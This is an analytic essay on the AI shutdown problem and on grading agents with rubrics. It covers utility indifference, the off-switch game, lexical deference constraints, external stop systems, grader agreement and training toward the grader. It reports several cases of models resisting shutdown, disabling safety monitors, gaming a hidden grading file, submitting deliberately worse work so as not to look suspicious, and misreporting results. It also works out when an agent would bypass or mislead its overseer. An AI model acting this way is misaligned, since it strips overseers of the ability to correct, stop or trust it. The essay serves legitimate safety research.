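An overseer who has approved a bad plan can still limit the damage if she can stop the agent carrying it out. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it changes itself or builds new agents.

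Corrigibility looks promising as a standard for resource-bounded agents, because an agent can stop when told to without knowing which action is best. But designers can specify deference either by having the agent calculate whether letting the overseer decide has the highest expected utility, or by giving it a rule of deference that applies before it calculates anything.

### Paying an agent to shut down

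Soares and colleagues study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have written a utility function for the task, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes. They want to combine it with a reward for shutting down so that the result meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
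3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

They knew of no utility function that met all five criteria. Finding one is difficult because the reward for shutting down has to be almost exactly right. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100, and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower this chance to 30 percent by writing a misleading report, which reduces the task's value by 1. If shutting down is worth 90, an honest agent expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while a misleading one expects 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 90 = 96.3. If shutting down is worth 110, the agent gains instead from a misleading report that alarms the programmers and raises the chance to 70 percent. The agent gains from neither report if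 the reward is between 96.5 and 101.5, and this range shrinks as misleading the programmers becomes easier.

In the simplest version of their model, a reward equal to the highest utility available without a press removes both incentives. But neither a resource-bounded agent nor its designer can usually compute that maximum.

Programmers could also add penalties for deception. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread.

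### Deference as a calculation

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the agent tries to maximize the overseer's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats her use of the off switch as evidence that its plan was bad.

In their game, the agent is considering an action with utility $U$ for the overseer. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational overseer who knows $U$ allows the action if $U$ is positive and otherwise switches the agent off. Waiting is therefore worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without asking, the agent can get only the better of acting and switching itself off, so its incentive to defer is

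$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0).$$

Suppose the agent is about to move a company's customer records to a new database. It gives the move a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10.

| The agent's choice | If the move is good | If the move is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

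Deferring gains 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the overseer is rational, the gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The reasoning is the same as for the value of a computation, except that the information comes from the overseer.

The game assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff. If asking delays the move and the delay reduces the payoff by 5, deferring yields 1, so the agent acts without permission. It stops deferring whenever the delay reduces the payoff by more than 4.

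The agent also has less reason to ask an overseer who makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the facts are, deferring is worth $6 - 10e$ before subtracting what the agent loses by asking. At an error rate of 40 percent, deferring is worth no more than acting at once. If the overseer were only as accurate as the individual debate judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, who were right 57.6 percent of the time, deferring would be worth 1.76, and the agent would do better to bypass her.

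An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But under the same formula that makes the car ignore a toddler, a more capable agent would ignore an adult whose judgment it rates poorly.

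Later work found more exceptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Without that assumption, even an agent that assists a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, it may have evidence that the old database is about to fail but no way to show it to her. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences by deferring.

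### When the agent only has estimates

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) proves that, for any beliefs about the payoff and about human irrationality, an agent's choice depends on five statistics. A resource-bounded agent doesn't have the true probabilities, so it has to estimate all five, and its errors affect whether it defers to the human.

In the database example, as long as the move is more likely to be good than bad, the gain from asking a rational overseer is ten times the probability that the move is bad. Suppose the agent puts that probability at 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.4, so it calculates a gain of 1 instead of 4. If asking lowers utility by 2, the agent goes ahead without asking and expects a utility of 8. At a probability of 0.4, the expected utility is 2 if it acts without asking and 4 if it asks. The agent's error about the database thus removes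 its reason to let someone correct that error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an agent overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Deference also depends on how long the agent thinks before it decides whether to ask. Suppose again that the true odds are 60 to 40 and asking reduces the payoff by 2. An agent that thinks no further will ask its overseer, which is worth 4. It could instead run a check that is right 90 percent of the time, and move the records only if the check finds no problem. It would then make a good move 54 percent of the time and a bad one 4 percent of the time, which is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. Running the check is therefore better than asking at once if it reduces the payoff by less than 1. After the check, the agent never asks, because whatever the result, the overseer's answer would add less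 than the 2 that asking takes away.

If the check is actually right only 60 percent of the time, the plan is worth just 2, and the chance of a bad move is 16 percent instead of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify the underlying problem as a limitation of their model, where the overseer's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If there is another source, an agent may have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult that source, and then decide. The agent's own reasoning is one such source, and it is always available.

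Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about agents that are uncertain of their goals. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants are more satisfying, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Deference as a constraint

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference above everything else the agent pursues. The agent has five objectives, in this order: wait for the overseer's approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Its total score is

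$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \alpha_i U_i,$$

with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that success at the task can never make up for a violation. If task utilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, the condition for deference is

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Let $B$ be 10, as in the database example, and let the weights be 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The agent scores +1 on deference if it waits and −1 if it acts without approval, so acting without approval loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. The agent waits because acting could gain it at most 85 points: 44 on truthfulness, 21 on avoiding irreversible effects and 20 on the task.

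The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether the move is worth 10 or −10, how often the overseer errs, or how much asking would reduce the payoff. None of these numbers can change its choice between asking and acting, so it has no reason to compute them for that choice, or to compute how long to spend computing them. A programmer can have the agent apply the rule before it estimates anything. This ends the regress for that choice, as Icard's automatic check does, but the regress continues for the agent's other choices, such as which action to propose and how long to look for one.

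However, the agent asks even when it shouldn't. It waits even if the penalty for asking is 5, and it waits for the toddler unless the designer has specified whose approval counts. It also has to ask before every action in Nayebi's version for longer tasks. If an agent takes 1,200 steps and the overseer needs 30 seconds for each, she spends ten hours approving them. A designer could limit the rule to actions with serious consequences, but then the agent has to work out which actions those are.

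Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent, since an overseer may approve a harmful proposal. The truth-telling objective helps, but the agent could still mislead her by truthfully reporting that every test of the new database passed without mentioning that it ran only three. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the agent off whenever her information suggests that shutting down would be better. The guarantee therefore depends on the overseer's judgment again, although the agent's deference no longer does.

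### A guarantee for imperfect planners

Nayebi's guarantee doesn't require a perfect agent. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ be the expected score that the agent loses by planning imperfectly, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ the largest error in its learned version of the total score. In a single decision, the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible is at most

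$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the margins by which deference, truthfulness and avoiding irreversible effects outweigh the objectives below them. With the weights in the example, the margins are at best 1, 3 and 1. If both errors are 0.01, the limit is about 12 percent. With weights of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 1, the margins rise to 20, 60 and 20, and the limit falls to 0.6 percent.

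This makes the standard attainable for an agent that can't find the best plan. But larger weights also magnify errors in the deference score, turning an error of $\delta$ into an error of $\alpha_1\delta$ in the total. The first two margins are always less than $2\alpha_1$ and the third is less than $\alpha_1$, so the limit stays above $8\delta$ whatever weights the designer chooses. If the deference score is off by 0.01 on its scale from −1 to 1, the guarantee can't get below 8 percent.

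The version for longer tasks is much more restrictive. It requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where $\gamma$ is again the weight of a reward one step later. The sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, and the margin for avoiding irreversible effects is less than $\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Widening the gaps doesn't help, because the sum grows with the weights. An agent that plans over hundreds of steps needs a $\gamma$ close to 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Nayebi lists adjusting the gaps for such agents as future work.

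### What an overseer can certify

An attacker might overwrite the agent's objectives, so Nayebi also asks whether an overseer could check that an arbitrary modified agent will remain corrigible. No program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any program $P$ and builds an agent that runs $P$ and violates corrigibility if and only if $P$ finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given $P$ finishes, and no program can do that.

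The theorem doesn't rule out checking particular agents. Suppose a programmer writes a short loop that looks for a stop signal before each action and exits if it finds one. We can prove that the loop obeys the signal, provided the agent can't rewrite the loop. Nayebi mentions restricting agents to types that overseers can check, but thinks people are unlikely to accept this.

The overseer can instead ask only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within its first $H$ steps, which is decidable. Nayebi proves that for moderate values of $H$, a verifier can answer this question in polynomial time using random numbers, without seeing the agent's weights or its users' data. He calls such cases a "decidable island".

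Certifying safety over a finite number of steps has limits in practice. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation within $H$ steps is exactly zero, and an overseer can't establish that by watching sample runs. If she watches 3,000 runs without a violation, she can be 95 percent confident only that violations occur in fewer than about one run in 1,000. A certificate for 10,000 steps also doesn't cover step 10,001, and an attacker who knew the limit could make the agent wait until then to commit a violation.

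### Recognizing a stop instruction

A priority rule saves computation only if the agent can tell when the rule applies. In Nayebi's model, the overseer's answer is either "on" or "off", so the agent has nothing to interpret. A real overseer might write "hold on, is that the live database?" The agent then has to work out whether this is an order to stop, which of its activities the message is about, and whether the sender has the authority to give such an order. More thought might change its conclusions, so the agent also has to decide how long to think about the message, which brings back the regress.

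For language models, Nayebi suggests scoring deference by the probability that the model assigns to a token meaning "stop". Reading this probability takes almost no computation, but the score is only as accurate as the model's understanding of the message. The resulting error is the $\delta$ that no choice of weights can remove.

Experiments suggest that such misunderstandings matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5,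 but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind strengthened the request in a follow-up and told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

Thorstad concludes that developers should make shutdown requests clear and explain the reasons for them. That is good advice for requests written in advance, but someone who sees an agent deleting customer records will type whatever comes to mind, which may be unclear or give no reason.

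Thorstad also thinks the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. He focuses on cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because arguments about existential risk depend on those cases. This focus makes sense for assessing the arguments, but complying only in those cases would be a poor rule for an agent to apply, because recognizing them may take far more computation than it has. An agent that can't identify the exceptions can satisfy the requirement more reliably by complying every time.

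### Stopping when in doubt

A designer can end this regress as well. She gives the agent a fixed amount of time to interpret each message and has it pause and ask if it is still unsure. Suppose a needless pause costs 1 and a missed stop instruction costs $M$. If $p$ is the probability that the message is a stop instruction, the agent should pause when

$$pM > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{M+1}.$$

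If missing a stop instruction is 999 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the agent should pause whenever it estimates the probability of a stop instruction to be above 0.1 percent. The designer can work out this threshold beforehand, so the agent only has to compare its estimate with it.

With such a low threshold, the agent will pause often. If it receives 10,000 messages a day and 2 percent of them exceed the threshold, it pauses 200 times. If the overseer needs five minutes to answer each one, she needs almost 17 hours to answer them all. She will probably start approving requests without reading them, which raises her error rate and makes the pauses less useful. Anyone who can send the agent an ambiguous message can also stop its work. Thorstad calls the performance that an agent loses to safety measures a "safety tax", and argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem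 impose a high one.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The agent that controls the chemical tank can't safely freeze, and leaving a database move half-finished may be worse than finishing it or never starting. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that defining safe shutdown behavior is itself a difficult problem. A designer can prepare a safe fallback for each task, such as restoring the old database, but only for situations she has foreseen.

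The default may also conflict with the condition that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. In Nayebi's scheme, switching itself off lowers the agent's deference score as much as acting without approval does, so an agent in doubt should wait for an answer rather than shut down. Thorstad drops the condition because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

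### Stopping a job from outside

An overseer can use a separate system to stop an agent, rather than rely on the agent to stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure. In November 2026, the company stated that this system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. Model output also stops if the system goes down. Stopping by default does fairly little harm here, since an interrupted training or evaluation job mostly loses time.

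The standard "no output more than 35 seconds after the order" is well defined, and an overseer can check it from a log. OpenAI's statement indicates that the standard is attainable even for very capable models, because the agent doesn't have to recognize or interpret anything. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and an agent that issues one database command per second could issue 35 more before it stops. The system also can't undo what the agent has already done.

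Corrigibility is a disposition, and neither a log of successful stops nor a single failure shows whether an agent has it. The system would halt a resistant agent too, and a cooperative agent with limited computation can misread an instruction. An overseer can respond to a misreading with clearer instructions, but may have to retrain or withdraw an agent that tends to resist. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI could not yet tell whether agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring were overzealous or tended to evade it.

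## Evaluation rubrics and the limits of the grader

To learn how an agent tends to behave, developers usually give it many tasks and score each attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the task "find out which of two databases is faster", the rubric might include "names the faster database", "runs both databases on the same data" and "finishes within 200 calls". The grader may be an expert or another language model. The score is the share of criteria the agent met, sometimes with extra weight on the important ones. Developers report the score when they test the agent and use it as a reward when they train it, which makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

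With a written list of criteria, the grader doesn't have to decide again for each attempt what counts as good work. But she still has to judge whether the agent met each criterion, and someone has to choose the criteria.

### Outcome, process and resource items

An outcome item scores the result, such as whether the agent named the faster database. A process item scores how the agent reached the result, such as whether it ran both databases on the same data. A resource item scores what the agent used, such as the number of calls.

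The same decision can score well on one of these items and badly on another. For example, the agent in the regress argument can choose a sure 100 or an unknown payoff that is equally likely to be 0 or 200. Calculating the unknown payoff before choosing would raise the agent's expected payoff by 50, but the calculation itself would lower it by 60. The agent takes the 100 without calculating, and the unknown payoff turns out to be 200.

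| Kind of item | Question for the grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did the agent take the option that paid more? | No, it got 100 and could have had 200 |
| Process | Did it skip calculations that cost more than they were worth? | Yes, this one was worth 50 and cost 60 |
| Resource | Did it use less than 20 on deciding? | Yes, it used nothing |

Subtracting 60 for the calculation doesn't change the outcome verdict, because an agent that calculated would have ended with 200 − 60 = 140. But beforehand, the agent could know only that calculating would leave it with either 140 or 40, for an average of 90, which is less than the sure 100.

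Thorstad's level separation lets a judge keep both verdicts, but a rubric has to combine them into one score. Suppose the outcome item carries 70 percent of the weight and the other two items share the rest. An agent that always calculates always picks the better option, so it scores 70 points every time. An agent that never calculates and takes the sure payoff of 100 scores 100 points when the unknown payoff is 0 and 30 points when it is 200, for an average of 65. Training on this rubric would teach the agent to give up 60 for information worth 50. The same happens whenever the outcome item has more than two thirds of the weight.

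Resource items are the easiest to check but mean little alone, since an agent can use few resources by doing nothing. Dahal and colleagues measure the share of its budget that an agent uses and interpret it alongside performance, because stopping early can be sensible and using every call can be wasteful. They also point out that a final score can't distinguish a run that never produced a correct proof from one that produced a correct proof but then submitted a flawed revision. A process item could separate the two, but the grader would have to mark every draft the agent stored.

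### Judging the agent by what it had

In October 2026, Foster suggested judging an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them. An agent could then behave correctly and still fail to reach its goal, if the failure was reasonable in the circumstances. By this standard, the agent that declined the calculation behaved correctly.

To apply the proposal, a grader needs to know what the agent had observed and remembered at the time and how much of its budget was left, all of which software can log. She also needs to know which computations and actions were open to the agent and what it could reasonably have expected from each, and she can't determine that from a log. In the example, the verdict depends on 0 and 200 being equally likely. If the agent's evidence had made 200 nine times as likely as 0, the unknown payoff would have been worth 180 on average,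 and the agent should have taken it without calculating.

Long runs take more work to grade. Foster notes that a failure may come from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable, and that researchers still need efficient ways to record what each decision depended on.

Foster also lists narrower criteria. One is a safety envelope, which specifies states that the agent must never enter, however reasonable its decisions seem. Proving that an open-ended agent will never enter them may be intractable, so Foster recommends a small separate mechanism that blocks any unsafe action the agent proposes. Another criterion is a threshold for good enough results, adjusted to the agent's resources. Someone has to set this threshold, and in the example the agent would pass at 90 but fail at 120.

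A third criterion, regret, fits the proposal badly because Foster measures it against an optimal policy with full information. That policy would have taken the 200, so the agent has a regret of 100 in this case and 50 on average, even though it did as well as its information and resources allowed.

### From marking steps to rewarding checklists

Developers first tried process items on math problems. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding language models for correct final answers with rewarding them for correct steps, a method known as process supervision. On grade-school problems, the two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, but the models needed feedback on their steps, or feedback from a model trained to imitate it, to reach those answers by sound reasoning.

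In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of individual solution steps and trained a model to predict them. When this model chose among many attempted solutions to each of 500 harder problems, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a model trained only on final answers.

Math suits this method because the answers are known and a person can usually tell whether a step follows. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) extended training to tasks without a single right answer, including medical questions. A language model scored each response against a checklist for that question. The checklist turns a vague judgment into several more specific ones, but the reward is still a grader's opinion.

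### How far graders agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often graders agree when there is no answer key. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 using a rubric. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68 percent for judgments when the researcher reported strong confidence.

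For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77 percent of the time. That figure overstates how well experts agree in general, because the benchmark leaves out close calls and cases where the researcher was unsure.

The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the 92 labels. Guessing would usually match 40 to 60 percent, and every other model fell within that range.

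A better rubric could prevent only some of the disagreements among the researchers. Baig and colleagues attribute 17 percent to a researcher misreading a proposal and 9 percent to a researcher not knowing about earlier work, both of which more time might have prevented. Another 21 percent arose because researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and a rubric could set those weights. But 23 percent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and no wording of the rubric would settle those.

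The models also had trouble following the rubric, under which graders were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that they based their verdicts on how well each proposal answered it 42 percent of the time. Removing the question raised their accuracy on 18 such pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 points.

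*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar result in management research. Eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches from four tiers of quality. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better, but such a grader is only as good a guide to research as those decisions.

Splitting a judgment into more items doesn't always help an automatic grader. RAND compared several grading methods with nonexpert human graders and found that a single rubric worked better than one divided into separate criteria. In several cases, the single rubric was at least as accurate as the nonexperts and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. So a model that can't judge research proposals may still be a good grader for easier work.

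### When two thirds of the items is a failure

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own tasks and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the rubric items on average. Epoch could hand a task over to a model only if the model scored 100 percent. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it.

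In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other language models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An attempt like this could meet many rubric items, such as running the experiment and producing a readable summary, even though its main conclusion was worthless.

Adding up item scores lets success on easy items compensate for failure on essential ones. Even a high average can hide these failures. If a task has ten essential items and an agent meets each with an independent probability of 95 percent, it meets all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

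*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a second round in November with six recent models. Graders scored the work by hand, and no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own work.

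### Training toward the grader

An agent trained on a rubric may learn to do good work, or it may learn to produce whatever it thinks the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards only good work, the two lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

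Researchers took a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task. The first copy broke the promise 87 percent of the time and the second 9 percent. With an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

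So the model's honesty now depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. These were intermediate versions, so the figures don't show how the released o3 would behave. But Højmark and colleagues also found a strong effect in gpt-oss-120b. Changing that model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 33 percentage points on average. In a version trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

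In one selected transcript, a model found a hidden grading file that checked for a certain code pattern and added that pattern to an unrelated program. Process items can be gamed in the same way. If an item requires an agent to consider whether a calculation is worth the computation it uses, the agent can write a sentence about that and then do what it would have done anyway.

Some users suspect that current models behave this way. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is a commentator's judgment, which Højmark and colleagues' method could test.

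### Who checks the rubric

Before relying on a rubric, a developer should check whether good work gets high scores. She can have experts judge a sample of the work and compare their verdicts with the rubric's scores. But she then needs a reason to trust the experts, and finding one may require other experts. The regress of justification that arises for the agent therefore also arises for the grader.

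*TASTE* includes several of these steps. Baig and colleagues test the models against researchers' labels, and the labels against other researchers' scores. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from two people to estimate agreement. They believe this estimate is slightly too low, which could also be tested.

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two experts make mistakes equally often and independently. If they agree 77 percent of the time, each is right about 87 percent of the time. But experts trained in the same field may make the same mistakes, and so agree often while being wrong. More comparisons by the same experts wouldn't reveal those mistakes.

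Other researchers check the labels against evidence other than more opinions. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions, labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores, and audited them against the papers. Epoch AI reviews other groups' benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in one batch Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four. A developer who relies on these reviews is trusting Epoch's review method, and someone could ask for that method to be validated too.

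### Where to stop checking

A developer can end the regress by setting a fixed budget for grading and validation, as a lawyer might decide to read each contract for three hours. The researchers in *TASTE* had 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes each, including discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 graded better with more effort, matching 48 percent of the labels at low effort and 60 percent at maximum effort. A developer who fixes the budget accepts some verdicts that longer study would have reversed, and she usually doesn't know which.

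Spot checks make better use of experts' scarce time. If a model grades 10,000 attempts and experts find 20 wrong verdicts in a random sample of 200, the model's error rate is probably between 6 and 14 percent. But a sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Experts also can't measure the model's errors precisely if they disagree with one another. An agent may prepare for the check, too. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

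Items that a machine can verify don't need an expert's opinion each time. A program can count an agent's calls, run its code against tests or check a formal proof, and people can examine a short checking program once and then reuse it. Such checks come closest to ending the regress, but only for what the program checks. A simple program can't check whether an agent compared the databases usefully for the client. Developers who drop such items because they are hard to verify will train agents to neglect them. Developers also have to keep the agent from reading or altering the checker.

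A grader who sees outcomes over many cases doesn't have to judge the agent's reasoning. In the 100-or-200 example, an agent that always takes the sure payoff without calculating gets 100 every time, while one that always calculates averages 90. In a single case, the agent that calculates can easily do better. Over 100 cases, the average difference of 10 is about twice its standard error, so the grader can be fairly confident that declining to calculate is better, even if she never knew the odds or the value of the calculation.

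She can no longer judge any single decision, and she needs many similar cases whose outcomes she can observe. For research proposals, this would take a great deal of time and money. Baig and colleagues based their proposals on human-written ones that each allow four months of work by one or two researchers and $15,000 a month for computing. Carrying out the benchmark's 50 proposals on the same terms could take $3 million of computing and 200 to 400 months of researchers' time, and someone would still have to judge which results were the most valuable.
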